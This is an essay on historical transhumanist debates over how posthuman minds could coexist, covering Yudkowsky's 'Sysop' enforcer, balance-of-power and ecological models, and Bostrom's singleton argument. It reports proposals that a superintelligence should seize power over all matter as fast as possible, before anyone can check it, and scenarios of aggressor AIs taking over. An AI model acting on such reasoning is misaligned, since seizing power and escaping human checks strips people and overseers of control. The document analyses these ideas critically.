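# One Enforcer, a Balance of Power or an Ecology: Three Proposals for Protecting Freedom Among Posthuman Minds

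## What has to be protected, and why enhanced minds change the problem

Transhumanists hold that people may use technology to outgrow the limits of human biology. Since the early 1990s, some of them have argued about how beings far more capable than present humans could live together without killing, enslaving or coercing one another. They call such beings *posthumans*: enhanced humans, *uploads* (human minds running as software on a computer) and artificial intelligences whose capacities far exceed those of anyone now alive. A *superintelligence* is a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that technology would soon create entities of greater than human intelligence, a change he compared to the rise of human life on Earth. The argument over how such minds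 could live together takes their existence as given.

Suppose a community of a thousand uploads and AIs lives near some unmodified humans. The software minds can copy themselves like files. They can also inspect and rewrite their own design, and a few have done this so successfully that they think thousands of times faster than the rest. All have access to *nanotechnology*, which in this debate meant machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. The strongest members could take whatever the others own, and a weak but reckless one might release something that kills everybody.

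### What protects people now

Laws and customs restrain people today partly because certain facts about human bodies and economies make those laws enforceable. At least four of these facts may stop being true.

Human beings are roughly equal in strength. Thomas Hobbes built his political theory on the observation that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody can rule by personal strength alone. Minds that redesign themselves are not limited to such small differences in strength. A mind that is better at designing minds may also pull further ahead with each revision, and eventually all the weaker minds together may be unable to stop it.

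Rulers also need other people to collect taxes, staff prisons and fire on crowds, and those people can refuse. Governments have often conceded rights to keep their soldiers and workers cooperating. A ruler with an army of machines doesn't need to bargain, and neither does an upload who staffs a government with copies of itself, at least until the copies diverge from the original.

Slow reproduction is a third, easily overlooked support. A child needs about two decades to become a voter, a worker or a soldier. Suppose an upload needs an hour to copy itself and every copy does the same. Given enough hardware, one mind becomes more than a million in twenty hours. If the community of a thousand gave each mind one vote or one equal share, that upload's copies would then hold 99.9 per cent of the votes or shares.

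Finally, advanced technology could remove the limits on how much harm one person can do. In the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. In a mailing-list post of June 1999, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called a free nanotechnological society "dynamically unstable", because any research laboratory in it could build either military nanomachines or a mind far beyond the human level. He expected such a society to end soon, in death or in superintelligence. Brian Atkins (2001) made the same point in *Re: Stem Cell Debate*, writing that a single "Blight", a term borrowed from a malignant superintelligence in a Vinge novel, is enough to wipe everyone out. The risk grows with population. If only one person in a billion would release such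 a thing in a given year, a population of six billion should expect six attempts a year, and stopping five of them would not be enough.

None of this is certain, and some of the same technology also protects people. A mind with copies in ten places survives the loss of nine. Terry Donaghe, an anarcho-capitalist on the same mailing list, asked in December 1998 what use anyone would have for government once nanotechnology let people feed, heal and defend themselves. Even Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, conceded that unrestricted technology for everyone might turn out to threaten nobody, for reasons present humans cannot understand, but he wanted a solution ready in case it was dangerous.

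### Attack and defence

Much depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is the resources needed to attack successfully compared with those needed to defend. This balance matters more among unequal minds. Suppose, as a crude model, that an attacker must spend *k* units of resources to overcome each unit a defender has spent. A mind can then hold out against a rival with up to *k* times its resources, so against a rival with a thousand times its resources it needs a *k* of a thousand. If *k* is below 1, even equals are unsafe, and each has a reason to strike first. A defensive advantage large enough to keep the peace among humans might therefore fail to protect the weakest members of a posthuman community.

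Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, considered two extreme outcomes for a thousand uploads who grow on separate hardware in space. If the laws of physics give defence an absolute advantage, all of them are safe. If offence has the advantage, they fight until one mind holds everything. He thought the first case extraordinarily unlikely "given the historical trend", though he did not explain the trend. He added that offence might have the advantage in physical reality and defence in software. An operating system can deny one program all access to another's memory, however hard the first program tries to get in.

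The balance also depends on what people have built by the time an attack comes. The Foresight Institute promotes nanotechnology, and its *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* assumes that someone will eventually escape arms control and make novel weapons. According to the text, protective machines spread through the environment like an immune system could be adapted to meet these weapons if several decades of peaceful development come first, or a few years with help from smart machines. It describes building these protective systems as by far the greatest challenge it discusses.

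### Three meanings of freedom

People on all sides of this dispute say they want to protect freedom, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In a March 2000 exchange, Yudkowsky's opponent D. den Otter asked what the public would think if a government gave everyone a chip implant that monitored and corrected their behaviour so that they could no longer intentionally harm each other. We can tell the different meanings of freedom apart by considering a woman who has such a chip and no wish to hurt anyone.

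Freedom as *no interference* means that nobody actually blocks or forces her choices. In this sense the chip does not reduce her freedom, since it never has reason to act, and it protects her from interference by murderers and thieves. Many libertarians treat a ban on starting the use of force as the foundation of a just society. Dale Carrico (2004), in *Trouble in Libertopia*, calls this an essentially negative concept of liberty, because it is about what others must not do to a person.

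The republican tradition in political philosophy understands freedom as *no domination*. *Domination* is being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. The woman is therefore dominated as long as the government can rewrite the chip's program, however well the government behaves. Den Otter was close to this view when he objected, as Yudkowsky quotes him, that being completely at something's mercy "is never a good idea".

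Freedom as *a wide range of options* depends on what she can actually do and become. The chips may widen her options by letting her walk down any street and work with any stranger, or narrow them if their program also forbids, say, all private chemistry. If every chip is removed, nobody can control her through hers, but she may not dare to go outside if her neighbours can then make plagues in their kitchens. A hermit alone on a bare asteroid suffers no interference or domination but has almost nothing to choose from.

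These differences partly explain why the old debates were so heated. In March 2001 Yudkowsky issued what he called his Standing Challenge, reproduced in Jim Fehlinger's *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001). He asked his critics to name one concrete thing that they should be able to do and that his proposed enforcer would not let them do. He ruled out any "intangible quality", such as having one's nanomachines fully under one's own control. This is a fair test of whether the enforcer would interfere with people or limit their options, but it excludes concerns about domination.

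### Three proposals and two questions

The first proposal is a single enforcer. Yudkowsky's version is the *Sysop* (computer slang for a system operator), a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all matter in human space and blocks violations of individual rights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader term *singleton* covers any world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a world government. Atkins (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, a bottom layer that prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it. A layer that nobody can remove also makes *lock-in* possible, where values or institutions can no longer be changed.

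Others would rely on a *balance of power*, in which no agent can dominate because its rivals are both able and willing to stop it. In a more civil version that the science-fiction writer David Brin calls *reciprocal accountability*, rivals expose and restrain one another's abuses under common rules.

The third proposal is the *ecological model*, in which order arises as agents adapt to one another, with no overseer and no fixed end state. In *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, Anders Sandberg (2001) sketched this as a society that never settles down, where disasters happen and countermeasures emerge. Unlike a balance of power, which requires that no agent become dominant, his model has no particular condition to preserve, and he accepts some disasters in exchange for continued growth.

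Each proposal combines an answer to who makes the rules with an answer to who has the force to uphold them, but the two questions can be answered separately. Atkins expected that people under a Sysop might form governments and societies of their own, or join none, which would mean many rule-makers under one enforcer. The novelist Greg Egan calls a self-contained community of software minds with its own rules a *polis*, and a thousand poleis could share one protector. In Brin's proposal, many rivals uphold one set of rules. In an exchange of June 2002, *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, one writer made the distinction explicitly. He objected chiefly to the absolute enforcement of ethical rules by whoever controlled the hardware, rather than to the exact shape of the rules, and he called such enforcement intrinsically evil whatever the character of the controller. His opponent asked whether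 the laws of physics were intrinsically evil too.

### From nanarchy to the Sysop

Most of this took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group centred in California. Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, dates their magazine, *Extropy*, to 1988 and the list to 1991, and describes a movement that wanted every technology as fast as possible and hoped to be rid of governments. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, most of the people the list attracted shared the magazine's radical libertarianism. The magazine's founder, Max More (1991), had argued in *Order Without Orderers* that transhumanists should accept spontaneous order, meaning order that arises without anyone directing it, as a constraint on their own plans. Readers with these views were very unlikely to welcome a proposal for one all-powerful enforcer.

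The idea had a forerunner in *nanarchy*. The *Nanotechnology Glossary N* (2008) credits the word to the computer scientist Mark S. Miller and defines it as automatic law enforcement by nanomachines or robots, without human control. Miller (2001), in *Nanarchy*, adds that planners would usually set up such a system for security or to prevent accidents, and that the machines would block attempts to overthrow them or to alter their programming outside permitted channels. A "nanarchist", by contrast, was someone who evades government control to use nanotechnology; the glossary attributes that word to Eli Brandt, in October 1991. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: goo hue*, brought nanarchy to the list that July under the name "blue goo", meaning nanomachines that guard against destructive ones and might also enforce the law.

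By 1999 the argument was about who should hold such power. Yudkowsky had written that if Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, succeeded first, it should immediately conquer the world to keep the technology from everyone else. *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression* (Yudkowsky, 1999) quotes an early September reply from a member who was more afraid of "control freaks" than of the bad guys, and who named Yudkowsky and den Otter as the worst of the control freaks.

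The word "Sysop" was in use by 12 March 2000, when Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, reopened an argument with den Otter that had lapsed some months before. Den Otter hoped that a group of humans would upload simultaneously, while Yudkowsky wanted a "Sysop Mind" that would let den Otter upload too and keep him from harming others. On 15 March Yudkowsky told another correspondent that trying to prevent a nanotechnology war was hopeless in the long run, and that the aim should be to delay it for a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers. By September a member he addressed as "'gene", presumably the regular contributor Eugene Leitl, had said he was sick of hearing how wonderful the Sysop would be, and Yudkowsky replied in the same tone in *Re: Earthweb from transadmin*.

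Fehlinger and Robert Bradbury (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, answered the Standing Challenge within hours on 15 March 2001. Yudkowsky (2001) replied to Fehlinger the same night in another message with the same title.

The exchange that set the ecological model against the Sysop began in August 2001, in a thread about a ban on stem-cell research. Leitl said he preferred the Santa Claus scenario. A member writing as "Reason" argued that a libertarian society could exist only if someone coerced the people who would set up a different one. On 3 August Atkins, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked, asked what the stable state could be "if not Sysop or total death". Sandberg answered that morning, and Atkins replied the same day. Sandberg recalled that an article on nanarchy in *Extropy* had already discussed many of the same issues, but Atkins had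 not seen it. Atkins also mentioned that the institute had removed almost all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier and now used the term "Transition Guide".

In December the argument continued on both the Extropians list and a second list, SL4. The writer Damien Broderick had suggested names such as Custodian and Steward for the enforcer. Yudkowsky objected that these words bring in ideas of human political authority, and on 6 December he reposted his SL4 reply to the Extropians list. The reply mentioned Gordon Worley's "Unix Scenario", in which the controlling layer is not a conscious mind. It also called the Sysop "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", meaning that the first friendly superintelligence would settle whether anyone needed one. A day later on SL4, in *Re: Sysop yet again*, Jeff Bone (2001) argued with Atkins about dangers that involve no enemy. Bone cited an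 actuarial estimate that people free of disease, old age and violence would still live only about 600 years on average, because accidents would kill them.

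## A single enforcing intelligence: Yudkowsky's Sysop proposal

Yudkowsky (2001) described the Sysop more fully in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* than he had on the mailing lists. The Singularity Institute released this book-length document in June of that year. Most of it concerns how to design what he called a Friendly AI, an AI whose actions help people and do not harm them. In a short interlude, he considered what such an AI would do after it had far outgrown human intelligence.

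Yudkowsky called an AI at that stage the *Transition Guide*. It would first have to decide whether to take great power at all, and he thought it should, as fast as possible. He argued that humans abuse power because evolution favoured those who did, and that a designed mind need not share the tendency. He said his recommendation depended strictly on the claim that only humans can be corrupted by power.

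### How the Sysop would work

Yudkowsky expected the Guide to begin by developing nanotechnology. A mind able to predict how proteins fold could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into proteins, giving it its first molecular tools as soon as the laboratories filled the orders. The Guide would then build a Sysop or turn itself into one. Tiny machines would spread across the Earth, and the Sysop would offer every living person a choice: upload and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System, stay on Earth, or take time to think.

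The Sysop would handle matter as an ordinary operating system handles a disk, carrying out some requests and refusing others. Yudkowsky imagined a man who dislikes any appearance of interference and can do whatever he wants with the mass he controls. If he tries to turn some of it into a laser aimed at your house, he gets an "illegal operation" error and nothing else happens. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to argue that an all-powerful enforcer need not be intrusive. The Sysop would still have to know what the laser is for, since pointing the same device at a bare rock would presumably be legal. Whether any overseer could keep track of so much is a separate question.

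People could build communities on top of this layer, each with a virtual operating system that Yudkowsky called a "Sysop skin". If someone wrote a skin that let him create another mind and abuse it, the layer underneath would intervene. The Sysop would also keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth to prevent abuses such as making an AI on a home computer to torment it. Yudkowsky himself doubted that the future would consist of communities like these, because that didn't seem strange enough to him.

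Dividing the Solar System was meant to give everyone an equal start. If the Sun is included, each share is about 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, roughly a third of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. Yudkowsky thought it would be fair to leave the Earth to those who stayed behind if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the Solar System, which by mass means at least about 18,000 people.

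Uploads who copy themselves every hour would soon ruin an equal division if the Sysop shared everything out again whenever a new mind appeared. Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing the Solar System once and tracking property after that. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give them at least one *Minimum Living Space*, which might be enough computing power to run at full speed and form new memories until more resources arrived from another star. Suppose a share contains 1,024 of these minimums. An upload who doubles every hour would use up the share in ten hours, leaving 1,024 copies with one minimum each, and nobody else would lose anything. But the division is equal only among people alive on the day it happens, and everyone created later depends on what a parent chooses to give.

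### Flipping through the deck

Yudkowsky argued for the Sysop by criticising Egan's *Diaspora*, where many software citizens live peacefully in separate poleis. He complained that Egan never explains why being free, immortal and rich made everyone peaceful, when one aggressor is enough to start a war.

Yudkowsky considered a scenario in which each new superintelligence becomes the operating system of its own polis, and people live in whichever polis has the version of Friendliness they prefer. Most of these superintelligences are good, and a few are "evil solipsist" AIs, which presumably keep to themselves. But sooner or later an "evil aggressor" appears and consumes everyone in the Solar System who is not already behind another superintelligence's impregnable defences. He compared this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up.

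Nobody knows how common aggressors would be among new superintelligences, whereas a deck of cards is certain to contain the ace. Let *p* be the chance that a given superintelligence is an aggressor that can win. The chance that the first *n* are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one such aggressor is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Yudkowsky gave no value for *p*, and the values below are only illustrations.

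| Chance per new mind | After 100 minds | After 300 minds | After 1,000 minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

If people keep building superintelligences, making each new mind a hundred times safer delays the disaster about a hundredfold but doesn't prevent it. Yudkowsky therefore didn't need a figure for the risk. But the formula is correct only if the draws are independent, the rate stays constant and the aggressor can win, and there are reasons to doubt all three conditions.

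If everyone copies one carefully checked design, the resulting minds will tend to be good or bad together. If the design has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed and, in the extreme case, every copy shares the flaw, the risk is still 1 per cent after 300 minds. Existing superintelligences might also help to inspect new ones. If their help halved the risk with each new mind, starting from 1 per cent, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent. The three-hundredth mind would also share the Solar System with 299 others, most of which would have a head start and a reason to combine against an attacker. If only one aggressor in ten could beat them, the chance of a catastrophe by the three-hundredth mind would fall from 95 to 26 per cent.

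A Sysop stops the sequence after a single draw, because nobody can then launch a hostile superintelligence. If its builders have the same 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong as anyone else, the total risk is 1 per cent, compared with 95 per cent by the three-hundredth mind in a world of separate poleis. One draw is safer than many for any constant *p*, and this is the best argument for the proposal.

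But a bad design does more damage when it is the only one. Hundreds of communities might flourish before an aggressor appears among them, and in Yudkowsky's own story those with impregnable defences survive it. Nobody could escape a bad Sysop. A Sysop can also be bad in more ways than a polis can. If 10 per cent of designs have foolish rules but would not attack anyone, about ten poleis in a hundred would have this flaw, and their members might move to one of the other ninety. A Sysop would have a 10 per cent chance of imposing the foolish rules on everybody. So a Sysop is more likely to be harmful than a polis is to be an aggressor, even when the same people build both.

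The Sysop must also stay good, since otherwise every year of its rule brings another chance that it will go bad. In March 2000 Yudkowsky told den Otter that if the Sysop didn't turn on people in the first few hours, they would be "safe forever". Den Otter replied that a few hours might be millions of years to such a mind.

### The hell polis

Perfect defences would protect every polis from the aggressor, but Yudkowsky thought they would cause an even worse problem. A ruling class inside one polis might create trillions of conscious victims and torture them. Nobody outside could intervene, because by assumption nothing can break the defences.

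By June 2001 Yudkowsky was less sure that attackers would have the advantage, and wrote that at the limit of technology the balance "could go either way". He used the hell polis to argue that a Sysop is needed in both cases, to stop the aggressor if attackers have the advantage and to stop the torturers if defenders do.

In some ways this argument is harder to answer. The torturers can do harm without defeating anybody, so the number of good minds already there makes no difference. If each polis had a one in ten thousand chance of being like this, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one among ten thousand poleis, and a single polis might hold more people than have ever lived on Earth. Even people who would almost never interfere with other communities may find it unacceptable to leave this one alone.

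A Sysop can only help if it is in place before anyone builds a perfect defence, because that defence would keep the Sysop out too. This puts pressure on the first superintelligence to act immediately, before anyone has had much chance to check it. The Sysop must also be able to enter every polis, including the good ones, so their inhabitants give up the one defence that would have protected them if the Sysop itself were bad. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely a bad Sysop is compared with a hell polis, and neither Yudkowsky nor his opponents had a way to estimate that.

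### Thirty per cent against a tenth of one per cent

Yudkowsky had tried to settle the matter with numbers fifteen months earlier, on 14 March 2000, when he told the Extropians that a Sysop had at least a 30 per cent chance of working. Without one, he said, uploading had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of working for any given person, even if the technology existed. He asked readers to set aside their instincts and emotions and consider only which number was larger. He hoped for a consensus among all the major Extropians and their organisations.

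The 0.1 per cent figure came from a message Yudkowsky had sent less than an hour earlier to a list member called sayke. He thought that if a thousand people wanted to become "Powers", the list's word for superintelligent beings, it was probably physically impossible for them all to do so at the same moment. He expected them to fight and one to win, which gave each a one in a thousand chance. When den Otter asked about the figures the next day, Yudkowsky answered that he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air" and that the 0.1 per cent was "a consequence of symmetry".

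The invented 30 per cent matters less than the 0.1 per cent. If the 0.1 per cent is right, the 30 per cent could be almost 300 times too high and the Sysop would still be the better choice. The 0.1 per cent is much easier to challenge, because it assumes a thousand contenders with equal chances and exactly one survivor. With three contenders, each would have a 33 per cent chance, which is better than the Sysop offers. A person who had good reason to expect to upload first would also have a much better chance than the rest, although the rest would then have less reason to help him.

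The assumption of a single survivor matters most. If a thousand Powers can live in peace with probability *s*, each survives with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)/1000, which passes 30 per cent when *s* is about 30 per cent. On Yudkowsky's figures, then, anyone who gives peaceful coexistence a one-in-three chance should prefer to upload without a Sysop. His only support for a lower probability was the "historical trend" in weapons.

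Sayke suggested that the Powers might instead reach a stalemate, go somewhere else, or do something only a Power could think of. Yudkowsky answered that the Sysop could then set everyone free with a clear conscience. This is a good answer if the Sysop works, but it doesn't help in the 70 per cent of cases where it fails. Sayke also proposed fleeing to Alpha Centauri, but Yudkowsky and den Otter agreed that nobody can outrun a Power and that even the Andromeda galaxy would not be far enough.

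The boxes also leave out what the winner of the fight gets, which is the entire Solar System. Yudkowsky dealt with this separately. He asked den Otter whether he would rather be certain of a six-billionth of the Solar System or have one chance in six billion of owning it all, and he argued that nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. His case depends on that claim. If a contender values mass in proportion to its quantity, a 30 per cent chance of a thousandth share is worth 0.0003 of the Solar System to him and a 0.1 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.001, so he should fight. If the value of mass grows with its square root, a thousandth share is worth about 0.032 of the whole. The 30 per cent chance is then worth about 0.0095, compared with 0.001 for fighting, so he should choose the Sysop. Most human desires are probably closer to the second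 case. Sayke wondered whether some project might need the whole Solar System, such as making a very special kind of black hole, and Yudkowsky replied that everyone would then cooperate on it.

People outside the contest among uploads had the most to gain from a Sysop. Den Otter thought that ascending minds would erase the rest of humanity if that was the most logical thing to do. If he was right, several billion people had no chance in a world of competing uploads, and even a Sysop with a 1 per cent chance of working would have improved their odds.

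### A prediction that facts could overturn

Yudkowsky had earlier presented the Sysop as something for Extropians to agree on. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that the Friendly AI, not a programmer, would decide whether the Sysop was a good idea. He called it "subgoal content", meaning something an AI would want only for its results.

It follows that new facts could change the answer, and he gave examples. The reason for a Sysop would disappear if someone showed that neither the aggressor nor the hell polis was a real danger, or that a Sysop would not help. He also listed statements that would, if they were true, lead a Friendly AI to create several independent civilisations instead:

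- No single entity can be trusted with power.
- It is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket.
- It is morally unacceptable to impose any one underlying moral rule, including this one.
- People who simply hate Sysops would suffer more frustration than the people in hell poleis.

He treated all of these as statements of fact, but at least one of them probably is not. Two people could agree on every consequence of a universal moral rule and still disagree about whether imposing it is acceptable. An AI could settle that only by applying some moral view, and its starting point would have come from its programmers.

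This framing answered the complaint that a few programmers were planning to appoint a ruler. Atkins used it with Sandberg in August 2001, adding that the AI could change its mind later if the arrangement failed or it found a better one. The institute's switch to the name "Transition Guide" also separated the AI that guides the change from one possible result of the change. But the AI would be judging whether it could itself be trusted with power, and because the prediction assumes that the AI is benevolent, it cannot reassure anyone who doubts that it will be.

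### From fixed rights to extrapolated wishes

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) declined to specify individual rights in advance. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people we wish we were. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a man who asks for one of two boxes because he wrongly believes it contains a diamond. Handing him the empty box would grant his request without giving him the diamond he wanted. The AI would make a similar correction for humanity as a whole, and act where people's corrected wishes agreed.

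Yudkowsky called this procedure an *initial dynamic*. It was meant to find out what arrangement people would choose, which might be something entirely different, including no AI at all. In a separate discussion of what would make "a Nice Place to Live", he brought back much of the Sysop idea. He imagined a small set of universal background rules that would work like laws of nature and that a person could learn in a reasonable time. But he would not build them into the initial dynamic, because they were his guesses and would be hard to remove if wrong.

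He applied the same reasoning to rights. He wrote that he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian, who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent, but was no longer sure. One of his examples was a six-month-old, who has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that served only each individual's own wishes might never let the child grow up. He also thought a collective procedure could later adopt strict individual rights, but a system that began with them could never vote to abandon them. He expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten rights himself.

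This caution brought back the danger that the Sysop was meant to remove. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20 per cent of people care about fairness, even after the AI has extrapolated their wishes. The other 80 per cent might then adopt a rule that anyone with computing power can do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them, which would leave none of the voters worse off. He admitted that this was "a real possibility" but refused to have the programmers prevent it, because they would be taking over the world if they fixed the result in advance. He guessed that people would choose a system with a bill of rights, but he left the choice to them.

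The remaining protection was an off switch. A *Last Judge*, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts at a different procedure. Only one outcome would still take effect, but it would be inspected before it became final. This protection also depends on who is in charge at that moment. *SIAI CV critique*, a response to the 2004 proposal, predicts that the United States government would take over any small group close to true AI once it understood what this meant for national security. In that case, Yudkowsky's rules for conscientious programmers might never apply.

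### Stable rules and constant help

Yudkowsky still believed that one mind could be far stronger than all others without ruling them. He argued in a comment on a November 2008 post by the economist Robin Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), that such a mind could be quite Friendly if it didn't kill people or tell them what to do. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from the same debate, he repeated that its builders should not give it values such as libertarianism or socialism merely because they thought these were good ideas.

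Yudkowsky's Fun Theory essays, about what would make a very good future worth living in, add a worry missing from the original Sysop proposal, that a powerful mind could take over people's lives by helping them. In *Free to Optimize* he imagines an AI that wants you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself and gives you the missing $250. Although you earned nearly all the money, your effort made no difference to the total, because if you had done nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million. An AI that gave everyone a flat million would be more generous and would control you less, because every dollar you then earned would add to your total.

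Yudkowsky concluded that one good way to help might be to give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use. People keep aeroplanes in the air by learning how gravity works and building accordingly, not by praying to it. He wanted a nicer world that was otherwise "free of meddling gods".

The Sysop of 2001 was already fairly close to this, since it would refuse one class of actions and otherwise leave people alone. But it is less like gravity than it seems, because it has to recognise a house, its owner and an attack, while gravity acts on a laser the same way wherever the laser points. Even a simple rule such as "nobody may harm anyone without consent" may therefore need a very complicated enforcer. A reader who commented on the essay similarly suggested that the rules people want may be so complicated that applying them takes intelligence.

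### The single draw in 2025

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, as reproduced in the critical blog post *counting arguments and ai*, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Another blog post, *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), describes Yudkowsky's present answer, no AI at all, as the opposite of the one he gave in a talk at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. According to the post, he proposed the Sysop there to an audience of five, who objected that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.

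Yudkowsky's practical advice has reversed. In March 2000 he told den Otter that people could not avoid the risk from AI, and that the sooner they faced it, the less chance there was that something else would kill them first. But the 2025 claim is about present methods, and a superintelligence built with much better understanding could still be a good one without contradicting it. His estimate of the chance that a single attempt succeeds has changed most, from 30 per cent to almost none. He worries about other groups' attempts for the same reason as in 2001, which is that one group going ahead is enough to create the danger. A ban would therefore have to hold everywhere.

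## The argument that only a single authority can restrain evolution and catastrophe

Yudkowsky's case for a Sysop depends on villains, such as an aggressor who consumes other communities or a ruling class that tortures its own citizens. Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that people could lose everything they value without any villains. Minds that do nothing but work might gradually crowd out minds that also make friends and listen to music. He thought only a singleton could prevent this. He later made a separate argument about inventions that put mass destruction within anyone's reach.

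### Why evolution might discard what people value

Life on Earth has grown more complex over billions of years, and most people now live longer and know more than their ancestors did. Bostrom calls the belief that evolution will therefore keep moving in a good direction the "Panglossian view". The record is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone able to think about the question would live on a planet where it survived, and would look back on unbroken success. And even if the rise of intelligent life was almost inevitable, it doesn't follow that the next stage will be good.

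In his view, people live comfortably today partly because they reproduce slowly, which uploads would not. Most people also have only a modest interest in having descendants, since otherwise far more of them would donate to sperm banks. Economies have therefore grown faster than populations, which has raised average incomes. Among uploads, this modest interest would give way to a stronger one, because those who most wanted copies would soon be the most numerous. Expanding into space would help only temporarily. A civilisation that expands at the speed of light has eight times the territory when it is twice as old, whereas a population that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until hardly anyone could afford another copy.

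In such a world a small loss of efficiency could decide who survives. In Bostrom's *Mindless Outsourcers* scenario, uploads rent specialised software modules for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for making their decisions. Those who still think for themselves lose business to the rest. The economy may end up with highly capable machinery but no conscious beings to enjoy what it produces. In *All-Work-And-No-Fun*, the workers remain conscious but spend all their time on drudgery, because jokes, love, sport and philosophy no longer help anyone to compete.

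Something similar may have happened when farming replaced hunting and gathering, which Assadi describes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* as an outcome nobody chose for humanity. Farmers got more food from each piece of land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced.

But competition can also preserve things that look useless. Peahens are attracted to a peacock's burdensome tail because only a healthy bird can carry one. Jokes and poetry may have spread among humans for similar reasons, and posthumans might keep them as proof of ability. Bostrom doubted this, because uploads need no mates and could hire auditors to inspect each other's abilities directly. He was less sure that outsourcing skills to separate modules would work better, because a mathematics module may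 work well only with a language module made to fit it. In that case, bundles of skills much like a human mind could remain the most efficient. Happiness might survive too, though nobody knows whether joy or fear would make digital workers more productive. According to Assadi, they might evolve to take more joy in their work, or to be more afraid of doing it badly.

If competition does favour the wrong minds, stopping them from arising would be hard. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfectly reliable, but minds also change as they learn, enhance themselves and exchange modules, and a society that banned all this would be static. Some people alive today would already give up leisure to have more copies of themselves, and Bostrom saw no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. He preferred to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds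 that live well. A single country could try this, but rivals that put everything into growth would eventually overtake it. Bostrom thought only a singleton could succeed, because it has no rivals.

### One per cent against 99 per cent

Bostrom calls minds *eudaemonic* if they remain conscious and keep up the activities that make life worth living. Suppose such minds hold 99 per cent of all resources and spend enough on friendship, art and play that their wealth grows by only 1 per cent a year. Another lineage holds the remaining 1 per cent, spends only on growth and grows by 2 per cent a year. The two are equal after *t* years, when

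0.01 × 1.02ᵗ = 0.99 × 1.01ᵗ, so *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.02/1.01) ≈ 466.

After another 466 years, the two lineages have swapped their original shares, and the fast one holds 99 per cent. Its starting size matters surprisingly little. If it began with a millionth of the total, it would draw level after about 1,400 years. With uploads, drawing level might take less than a year. If the fast population doubles every ten days and the slow one every twenty, a fast lineage starting with 1 per cent draws level in about 133 days.

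In year 466, the eudaemonic minds are about 104 times as rich as they were at the start, but their share of total wealth has fallen. Bostrom distinguishes this from the usual evolutionary outcome, in which the losers run out of resources and die. He considers both disastrous, because the winners use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly that existing people stay alive and free could accept a falling share as long as nobody takes what those people have.

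### Saving, property and the end of the race

The slow lineage could grow faster by spending less. If it cut its spending enough to grow by 1.9 per cent a year, the fast lineage would need about 4,700 years to catch up. If it saved everything, it would keep its 99 per cent indefinitely. The expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race for territory will end when there is no more to claim. The slow lineage could match its rival's growth until then and enjoy its wealth afterwards. If growth stopped after only 200 years, the fast lineage would have about 7 per cent even if the slow lineage had saved nothing extra.

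Saving has a drawback, since savers must live like their competitors for as long as the competition lasts. Bostrom noted that minds who foresee this competition may cut back on worthwhile activities long before anyone overtakes them. But an upload who expects to live for billions of years might reasonably accept a few centuries of hardship.

Secure property would protect the slow lineage even if the lineage didn't save, since its rivals could take over unclaimed resources but not its own. Bostrom gave three reasons not to rely on owners and markets. Powerful competitors might rob the others, or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Values may also drift. If one-thousandth of eudaemonic wealth passes each year to owners who care only about growth, and none passes back, those owners will hold half of it after 693 years, even when both sides grow equally fast. Finally, if a million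 people all want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, each may leave it to the others to pay. This problem is smaller among minds who don't age, because anyone who plans to be alive then has a selfish reason to save.

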